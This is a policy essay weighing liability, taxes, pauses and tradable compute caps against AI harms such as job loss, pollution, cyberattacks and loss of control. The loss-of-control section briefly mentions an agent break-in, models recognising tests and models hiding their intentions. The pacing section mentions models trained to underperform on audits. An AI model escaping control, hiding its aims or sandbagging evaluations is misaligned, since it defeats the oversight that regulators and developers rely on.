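In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, and that deployment will also take decades. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few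 developers because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. They don't oppose regulation in general, and Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

The Hugging Face incident is awkward for this view because it happened during development, before any customer had used the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected agents trained to maximise a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. But fairly ordinary security measures would probably have prevented the break-in, which fits their view well.

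The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends those who put catastrophe first, arguing that nobody can give objective odds of nuclear war either. It cites two groups of skilled forecasters whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war differed tenfold. It also points to early March 2020, when some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. It concludes that we should act on the best available estimate and not treat uncertainty as safety. That is a good reason not to ignore loss of control, but we still need an estimate to decide how much to give up to prevent it.

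Critics of the pause letter also feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 and found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed concerned about current problems. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. The experiments measured public concern, so legislators and funders could still be neglecting present harms.

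The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, and that it would stop being normal if it got there within the next decade. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that developers should face independent audits. Much of the dispute over which harms matter is therefore about how soon such systems will arrive.

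### Four tests for incentives

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed what should decide between lawsuits and safety rules. He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the people causing harm could pay for it, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about AI than regulators do, which favours lawsuits, but the answers about payment and escape vary from one harm to another. Combined with Weil's point that liability needs near misses, they suggest four tests for whether incentives can work:

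1. Can anyone trace the harm to a particular developer?
2. Can money compensate the victims, and could the developer pay it?
3. Does the harm come in small instances from which courts and companies can learn?
4. Does it happen where the law reaches?

Contaminated baby formula passes all four tests. The maker's name is on the tin, the maker can usually pay for the harm, the first few illnesses reveal the problem, and the company is subject to the law of the country where the babies live.

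A tax can sometimes work when nobody can trace a harm to whoever caused it. Weil points out that officials can easily measure carbon dioxide emissions but can't trace a flood to a particular factory, so a tax suits climate change better than lawsuits do. He thinks lawsuits suit AI better than a tax does, because people can often trace an accident to a developer but can't measure in advance how much risk a training run adds.

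A pause on training more capable models has a different weakness, because it leaves existing models running. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by late 2025.

### Injury to users

When a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, the saved conversation shows which product he was using. His family can sue in their own country, and a large developer can afford the damages, although Character.AI had little money to pay them. Other companies can learn from the case. It is harder to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because people at risk of self-harm often have several problems at once.

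Slower injuries fail the first test. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. There is also early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out companion apps, so a court would struggle to tell whether an app had caused a particular user's loneliness. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between cars and social media. A crash caused by a faulty car quickly damages the maker's reputation, while researchers still disagree about what social media does to people, and competition has made companies' feeds more aggressive. Until the science improves, requiring companies to share chatbot usage data with researchers would help more than liability.

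A pause on training would do almost nothing about the chatbots in these lawsuits, because they already exist. If it also banned retraining, it could delay a safer replacement, though the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow a modest amount of retraining. To stop a harmful chatbot, regulators need to restrict its sale.

### Lost jobs and falling wages

Evidence of job losses was still limited in late 2025. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

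Liability can't help a writer who loses work to AI, because the law doesn't treat losing to a cheaper competitor as a wrong. The economics also differ from those of pollution. Suppose a company pays a copywriter $50,000 a year and replaces her with an AI service that costs $5,000, and she finds other work at $35,000. The company saves $45,000 and she loses $15,000. Together they are $30,000 better off, whereas the dye factory and the fishery were worse off together. A levy of $15,000 on the company would cover her loss, and the company would still make the switch. Only a levy above $45,000 would save her job. Taxes can therefore share the gains from AI without slowing it, but only if a government spends the money on people like her.

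A pause's effect on job losses depends on whether existing or future models cause them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses take decades to absorb a new technology, existing models could keep replacing workers for years after training stopped. If the AI Futures Project is right, most of the losses will come from models that don't exist yet, and a pause would delay those losses for roughly as long as it lasted. The delay would be more useful if governments used it to prepare unemployment benefits and retraining.

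### Energy and pollution

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expects their consumption to roughly double by 2030. Varoquaux and colleagues write that a general-purpose model uses more energy on a task than a model built for that task. A higher electricity price would therefore push some customers towards smaller models, even if it hardly affected a frontier developer.

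Local pollution passes most of the tests. When xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis without air permits, neighbours knew whose turbines they were, and American law already covered the fumes. The civil rights group NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue, but county officials approved permits for 15 turbines the next month, so the law did not stop xAI from burning gas. A resident with asthma would also have trouble proving that these turbines caused it, because the city has plenty of other industry. Permits and charges for each tonne of pollution do not require that proof.

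A pause on training might save little electricity. Varoquaux and colleagues cite older figures in which running finished models accounted for about a third of Meta's AI carbon footprint and 60 percent of Google's AI energy use. Gan's reading of one frontier developer's accounts suggests that training and research now take a larger share. But a developer that had to stop training would probably use its chips to serve customers instead, because it has already committed to pay for the computing. Electricity use would fall only if customers didn't want the extra capacity or the pause also covered data centres.

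### Concentration of power

Varoquaux and colleagues describe how scaling sends money back to companies that are already large. Three big cloud providers supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and startups often spend most of their early funding on renting computers from such providers. A university that can't afford the computing has to work with the same companies, which makes it less likely to challenge their methods.

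This harm fails the second and third tests. A voter can't sue a company for having too much influence over what people read, and money wouldn't restore that voter's say. Weil classes political disinformation and election interference as harms that courts can't compensate. Small losses of influence are also easy to miss until they add up. Competition rules and public ownership can address the cause, though Gan's results suggest that more frontier developers would speed up the race. The harm could also fail the fourth test if the companies become powerful enough. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* argued that a corporation able to disrupt the world economy would care much less about complying with national laws.

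Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on who may build powerful AI to reduce competition. The AI Futures Project replies that a treaty to slow down would restrain the biggest companies most and so reduce both their power and the risk of catastrophe. Its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios. Both could be right about different rules. A training limit that is the same for every developer would let others catch up with the leaders but not pass them, while a licence that lets only a few companies approach the limit would give those companies a protected market. Under either rule, the leaders would keep their customers and data centres.

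### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

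Investigators may be able to trace an attack that used a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can keep records of what people do with it. They usually can't if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and ran it on their own computer. Even with records, blame can be hard to assign. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon, but no company could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause.

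Companies and courts can learn a lot from small cyberattacks, but a biological attack might come without warning. Incentives therefore work much better against hacking than against pandemics. They work mainly on the developers and software companies that could prevent hacking, since the attackers are often abroad.

A pause can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and the safeguards on those models are relatively easy to remove. But a pause could still help defenders, who now have to prepare for a more capable model every few months. If training stopped everywhere, open models would catch up with the frontier and then improve much more slowly, and defenders such as hospitals would have time to fix the weaknesses that existing models can find. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan object that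 open models are at most a few months behind, so restrictions gain little time. That is a good argument against restricting access to American models while others keep training, but it doesn't apply to a pause that binds everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into defence, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the software that schools and power grids use. These measures also protect against harms from existing models, which a pause doesn't. They need money and coordination, though, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government has been bad at providing.

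### Loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. The July break-in, which came after that assessment, was a serious failure of control, though OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

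People could probably trace a takeover to the developer that trained the model, but that wouldn't help if the courts no longer worked. The third test is the disputed one, because a dangerous model might fail in small ways first, as OpenAI's did, or hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to watch it. The AI Futures Project compares that to relying on ordinary internet security against a foreign intelligence service. The comparison assumes an AI system much more capable than today's, so the disagreement about evidence again depends on forecasts.

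A pause can prevent a catastrophe caused by an AI model better than any incentive reform can, because it can stop a developer from training the model. This assumes the dangerous model has not been trained yet. If an existing model proved able to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to shut it down or restrict its use. Both camps in the Asterisk essay already want to keep current AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, which would be a rule on deployment.

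### Military rivalry

Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear reason for countries to race towards careless civilian AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't cover military AI, whose purpose is to hurt somebody else.

Commercial incentives currently favour military work. OpenAI softened its ban on military uses in 2024, which opened up new revenue, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025. A government could use the same contracts to demand safeguards. But foreign victims of a military strike would find it very hard to win damages, since American law bars most claims over combat in wartime. Weil warns that liability becomes less effective if governments nationalise AI, and that developers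 may be unable to protect their models from a foreign state's hackers.

A pause could limit the next generation of military models if it bound the main rivals, including their armed forces. If it exempted national security, the race would mostly continue in secret. In either case, armies could keep adding existing models to drones and targeting systems, so limiting those weapons would require a separate agreement.

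### The harms compared

A dagger (†) in the table marks a judgment that depends on a disputed estimate. The main disputed estimates are how soon much more capable AI will arrive, how much computing power developers would shift to serving customers during a pause, and whether dangerous models will show warning signs before a catastrophe.

| Harm | What incentive reform can do | What a pause on training can do | What neither reaches |
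|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to users | Make developers pay for acute injuries and design safer chatbots | Almost nothing | Slow harms whose cause nobody can prove |
| Lost jobs and falling wages | Share AI's gains with people who lose income | Delay the losses that need better models† | The loss of a career, as distinct from its pay |
| Energy use and local pollution | Charge for electricity and emissions | Little, if the chips go to customers instead† | Emissions in countries that don't charge for them |
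| Concentration of power | Limit market power and spread ownership | Stop the leaders getting further ahead, or protect them, depending on the rule† | Influence that companies already have |
| Cyberattacks | Reward safer models and quicker repairs | Give defenders time to catch up† | Attacks with models people have already downloaded |
| Biological weapons | Discourage careless releases, but not cover the cost of a pandemic | Delay models that would give attackers more help† | Attacks that existing models or ordinary science make possible |
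| Loss of control | Penalise small failures, if there are any† | Delay dangerous models while researchers look for safeguards† | Existing models that turn out to be dangerous |
| Military rivalry | Set conditions on government contracts | Limit future military models, if rivals agree and armies are included | Weapons that use existing models |

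## When does a limit work better than a price, and can they be combined?

A government can strictly limit AI scaling with a pause or put a price on it with a tax. The better choice depends partly on how the harm would occur. Loss of control could be a single sudden disaster, while pollution and job losses grow gradually as companies use more AI.

### Weitzman's rule

Suppose a regulator wants the owner of the dye factory to treat 50 barrels of waste a week, and treating the fiftieth costs $50. The regulator can order the owner to treat 50 barrels or charge $50 for each barrel dumped, and the owner will treat 50 either way. But regulators have to estimate costs, and limits and taxes go wrong in different ways when the estimate is off. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better on average:

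Δ = σ²(c − h) / (2c²)

Δ is the expected advantage of the tax over the limit, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of treating one more barrel. That cost rises by c with each barrel treated, and the harm from dumping one more barrel rises by h with each barrel dumped. (Weitzman writes C″ for c and −B″ for h.) If h is larger than c, the limit is better.

In the two examples below, the true cost is equally likely to be $10 a barrel above or below the estimate, so σ² is 100.

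| | Harm rises steeply (h = $4, c = $1) | Cost of cutting back rises steeply (h = $1, c = $4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of barrels to treat | 48 or 52 | 48 or 52 |
| Number treated under the limit | 50 | 50 |
| Number treated under the tax | 40 or 60 | 47.5 or 52.5 |
| Average weekly loss from the limit | $10 | $10 |
| Average weekly loss from the tax | $160 | $0.63 |
| Δ | −$150 | +$9.38 |

Under the tax, the owner treats barrels until the next one would cost more than $50 to treat. In the first example, an unexpected $10 increase in the cost per barrel makes the owner stop ten barrels early, and those ten untreated barrels do a lot of harm. In the second, the same increase makes the owner stop only two and a half barrels early, which is close to the best choice.

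The tax's disadvantage in the first example is much larger than its advantage in the second. Weitzman noticed the same asymmetry and thought that planners who wanted to avoid very bad mistakes would often prefer limits. For instance, a government that needs a certain number of planes for an emergency rescue should order that number rather than offer a price that might attract too few.

### Danger past an unknown point

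Suppose scaling is safe up to some level of capability, beyond which a model would escape control and do $10 trillion of damage. If everyone knew that level, a limit just below it would be better than a tax, because a tax set slightly too low would let developers scale past the safe level.

Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, and that weakens the case for a limit. Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to be any of the next 100 steps in capability. Seen from the start, each step adds a 1 percent chance of disaster, or $100 billion of expected harm. The last step adds no more than the first, so h is zero and, under the formula, a tax of $100 billion a step is better than a limit. If researchers then narrowed the danger down to steps 41 to 45, the first 40 steps would add no expected harm and each of the next five would add $2 trillion. A limit at step 40 would be best.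 The case for a limit therefore gets stronger as evidence locates the danger. The choice may matter less in practice, since a tax of $100 billion a step would stop nearly everyone anyway.

Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in Weitzman's formula, because it makes limits and taxes equally inaccurate. But he adds a correction for cases where harm and cost rise together. Suppose that in the second example, treatment costs $10 more than expected exactly when each barrel does $10 more harm. The tax then leads the owner to treat fewer barrels just when treatment is most useful, and the limit is better by about $16 a week. Harm and cost probably rise together in AI too, because a discovery that makes the next model more capable would make it both more expensive to give up and more dangerous.

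### Where the assumptions fail

Weitzman's formula assumes that the regulator can enforce either a limit or a tax. Both would require measuring compute, which is hard if developers hide it. A limit might require less measurement, since inspectors would only have to check that no company had exceeded it, whereas a tax office would have to measure how much each company used. Weitzman makes the same point about mines, where officials can't measure the pollution seeping into the ground but can easily check what equipment the owner has installed.

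The formula is also an approximation for small errors, but estimates of AI's danger differ by factors of a thousand. It leaves out rivalry between developers. Each developer's reason to scale depends on what the others do. A tax leaves that reason in place, while a common limit removes much of it.

Weitzman considered only a single price or a single limit. Kang (2026), in a paper also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, lets the regulator use any schedule of charges and judges each by its worst case. If the regulator knows the average harm but not who causes it, the best policy for a harmful activity is still a plain ceiling. A tax drives out the people who value the activity least. They might be harmless, while the people who value it most pay the tax and do the damage. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that the people who value the activity most do less harm than average. Kang's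 model is about consumers, but frontier developers are probably both the keenest buyers of compute and the most dangerous, which is a reason to prefer a ceiling.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that knows more than the regulator and learns about a technology's dangers while developing it. In the model, a tax on each unit of research can perform arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, the lack of accidents keeps the developer just optimistic enough to continue, even though stopping would be better for society. The rule that performs best in the worst case charges a single fee at the start, then allows research without further charge up to a hard quota. The model includes no rival developers and assumes that nobody can break the quota.

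### Four earlier limits

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have respected it. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, they replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded only in 1976, so hardly anyone lost money by waiting.

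The US government had more leverage in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. It was binding only on research the government funded, and officials could only ask other researchers to stop. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such experiments one by one before funding them. This didn't settle the argument, and in May 2025 an executive order again halted funding for dangerous research of this kind.

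The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent for a worldwide ban. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments soon tightened this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer members' extra costs. Every UN member joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers. When somebody began making one of these chemicals illegally, scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere, traced a large part of them to eastern China, and saw them fall again. The US combined its limit with a price by giving companies tradable quotas and taxing CFCs from 1990. The tax took back some of the windfall that producers gained from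 scarcity.

Congress combined a cap with a price to reduce acid rain. According to Stavins (2005), in *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*, the goal was to halve sulphur dioxide emissions from their 1980 level, a cut of 10 million tons. The first phase covered the 263 dirtiest generating units at 110 power plants. A plant needed an allowance for each ton it emitted and could sell any it had left over. By 2004 power plants were emitting about a third less than in 1990. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, call the programme a great success by almost all measures. However, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute much of the saving to earlier railway deregulation, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal. Court decisions and new regulations later caused the market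 to collapse.

| Limit | Who had to comply | What they stood to lose | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small scientific community | Time, but little money | Safer experiments |
| Virus research | 21 projects at first | Federal grants | Other virus research |
| CFCs | Chemical makers and their customers | A small part of the makers' sales | Sell or use replacement chemicals |
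| Sulphur dioxide | 110 power plants at first | The cost of cleaner power | Burn cleaner coal or filter the smoke |
| Frontier AI | A few developers, and rival governments | Growth that investors value at more than $1 trillion per company | Sell existing models |

The small number of AI developers favours a limit. Weitzman found that taxes do better when there are many independent producers, because a tax leads those with the lowest costs to cut back most. In the first dye example, the limit's advantage falls from $150 to about $17 if the same work is split among three factories whose costs are unrelated, and with five, the tax does better. AI developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which makes them more like one factory than five. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI with a levy on large models, argues more simply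 that corrective taxes are appealing when billions of people each do a little harm, but that probably fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of winning the race to AGI.

An AI limit is much harder to keep than the four earlier limits because it threatens developers' profits and leaves them without a comparable substitute to sell. None of the earlier limits asked companies to stop improving their main product while a rival might secretly continue. CFC makers could sell the replacement chemicals, and power companies could keep selling electricity. An AI developer could keep selling its existing models, but it would lose the growth it needs to pay for computing it has already ordered.

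### Limits that follow the evidence

Regulators can revise a limit as evidence arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies such a limit, a cap on how far a technology can advance in each period. Some of the evidence comes only from building the technology, and some comes from waiting. Among the rules the paper considers, this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. It is also the only rule with that result that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

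The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests several practical versions. In one, developers must use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Outside testers measure the developers' internal models, and the government adjusts the shares if capabilities grow too fast. Developers might train their models to underperform on the tests, though the project thinks auditors could probably catch this. A developer could also have a customer generate training data and send it back, so the project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

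In another version, developers could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The most ambitious version would limit danger directly by having outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep that risk below, say, 1 percent a month. The project admits that a government could abuse such a subjective measure to punish a company it disliked.

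Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares a ceiling on danger with fixed shares of compute. Under the ceiling, danger stays put and the delay varies. Fixed shares do the reverse. He sets both rules to delay AI by a year if safety research is as productive as he assumes, then makes it less productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the risk ceiling | Delay under fixed compute shares |
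|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 25 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 52 months | 12 months |

If safety research achieves nothing, the fixed shares increase the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. The ceiling avoids this false sense of safety, but a country whose rival is a year behind can't wait 52 months.

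A government might promise to keep danger under the ceiling and delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, no rule can do both if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes. One rule does both if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive. It puts all compute into safety research for a year, then follows the original development path, with all spare compute still going to safety. This lowers the risk from 75 to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills could hardly survive that. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers under a milder version lose only 4 percent of the value they would get from AI over five years, but they still lose about half of what they would get in the first two.

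### Permits that companies can trade

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Suppose a permit costs $100 million. A careless developer that needs two permits per unit of compute would pay $2 billion for a ten-unit run, while a careful one that needs half a permit per unit would pay $500 million. The difference gives developers a strong incentive to be careful, or at least to do well in evaluations. But if every developer qualified for the lower rate, the same permits would allow four times as much compute as they would if every developer needed the higher one.

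Europe's carbon market shows that regulators can recover from a bad start. They issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. A cap on AI would loosen as methods improved. At the usual rate of threefold improvement a year, the regulator would have to withdraw two-thirds of the permits every year to keep the cap equally strict.

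Trading suits carbon because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the damage from a unit of compute depends on where it is used. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's paper, finds that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the things they limit aren't perfect substitutes. If three developers had 100 permits each, the leader might buy the other 200 and train a model three times as large as any of them could have alone. A developer could also save permits for several years and use them all at once, producing the kind of jump that people fear after a pause. A tradable cap would therefore also need a limit on each training run.

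Other permit schemes have different aims. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's long-term proposal, countries would cap the production of computing and robots, auction the permits and share the money among citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. The scheme would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to buy permits before building anything, but ownership would remain concentrated. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes capping only the compute that companies use to run models, to save energy and help smaller firms compete. This cap would do little about the danger of training more capable models.

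### The layered proposal

In June 2026, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposed using limits and taxes together, each for the harm it suits best. It would put four restrictions on AI companies:

| Restriction | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A yearly cap on each company's research compute | Slow the discovery of better methods, and so reduce catastrophic risk |
| A tax on research compute that rises as a company nears the cap | Give society time to adapt |
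| A cap on the compute in any single training run | Stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one huge model |
| A tax on using AI that is higher for more capable models | Slow the loss of jobs |

The proposal relies on a "critical window", the period when AI is capable enough for people to learn how to make it safe but not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. A six-month pause before the window opens would be wasted. The restrictions should start before the window and continue through it, and regulators could tighten or loosen them as they learn more. Companies that made a convincing case for their safety would get a higher research cap.

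This matches tools to harms better than most proposals do. It also covers research compute, which limits on final training runs mostly miss. The rising tax is the most doubtful part. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, the best rule has no such tax below the quota, because the tax would distort the developer's decision about when to stop. They weren't considering harms that build up gradually, though, so the tax might still be worthwhile for those.

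Companies could evade the research cap by splitting into several firms or by recording research as customer use. Inspectors could roughly check a company's research compute by subtracting its customer use from all the compute it owns. Caps on each company would also hold back the leaders more than the followers, so more companies would be close to the frontier. The tax on using AI can't be very high, because customers would switch to models they can download and run themselves. Under the proposal, this tax would be introduced only if capable models were replacing workers. According to the proposal, nobody has a simple way to measure how capable a model is for tax purposes.

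### Do limits and incentives help each other?

Incentive reform can make a limit easier to keep if it reduces the reward for cheating. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, each needs at least a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. Suppose trade penalties lowered the payoff from successful cheating from 3.2 to 2.8, with complying still worth 2.5 and an open race 1.0. The necessary chance would then be

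(2.8 − 2.5) / (2.8 − 1.0) = 17 percent

Inspectors would need to be only about half as good. The Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way, by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and helping to fund the costs of joining. But not every incentive helps. A tax on declared compute gives companies another reason to hide some of it, and a cap that makes permits valuable also makes illegal computing more profitable.

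A pause can give governments time for reform, but six months is probably too short. The first federal guidelines on recombinant DNA came 23 months after the moratorium, and the pause on virus research lasted 38 months before a review process replaced it. Congress passed the sulphur dioxide programme in 1990, and its first phase began in 1995. AI legislation might move faster in an emergency, but courts and insurers would still need cases and data. Governments could start on disclosure and liability now, before any pause, and use what they learn to decide where to set a limit.

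### What could pass

The American public is more worried about AI than Congress's record suggests. In a Future of Life Institute poll from autumn 2025, 64 percent of adults thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions may have raised that figure. The recent Politico poll on the danger to humanity also suggests that the public is worried. But someone who worries about AI doesn't necessarily support a particular bill or choose a candidate over the issue.

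In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. The vote shows that senators didn't want to stop the states from acting, but it isn't evidence that they would support a pause on AI scaling.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills, and most non-tax bills will need Republican votes in the Senate. The Sanders–Casar ban therefore has very little chance before 2029 unless a disaster changes minds. Bills with sponsors from both parties look more promising, including Hawley and Murphy's bill on liability for hacking and Schiff and Banks's antitrust bill, which would let developers agree on limits among themselves. States can already pass incentive reforms, but few would want to drive developers away by setting their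 own limit.

The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Companies generally have more reason to fight a binding cap than a disclosure law, which costs them little.

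A policy can also lose political support it once had. Schmalensee and Stavins note that Republican administrations championed the sulphur dioxide market, but conservative politicians later demonised cap-and-trade. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers passing a weak limit early, while it is still uncontroversial, and tightening it later if the evidence justifies it. It also gives the counterargument that a government with the power to slow AI might use it even when another tool would work better.
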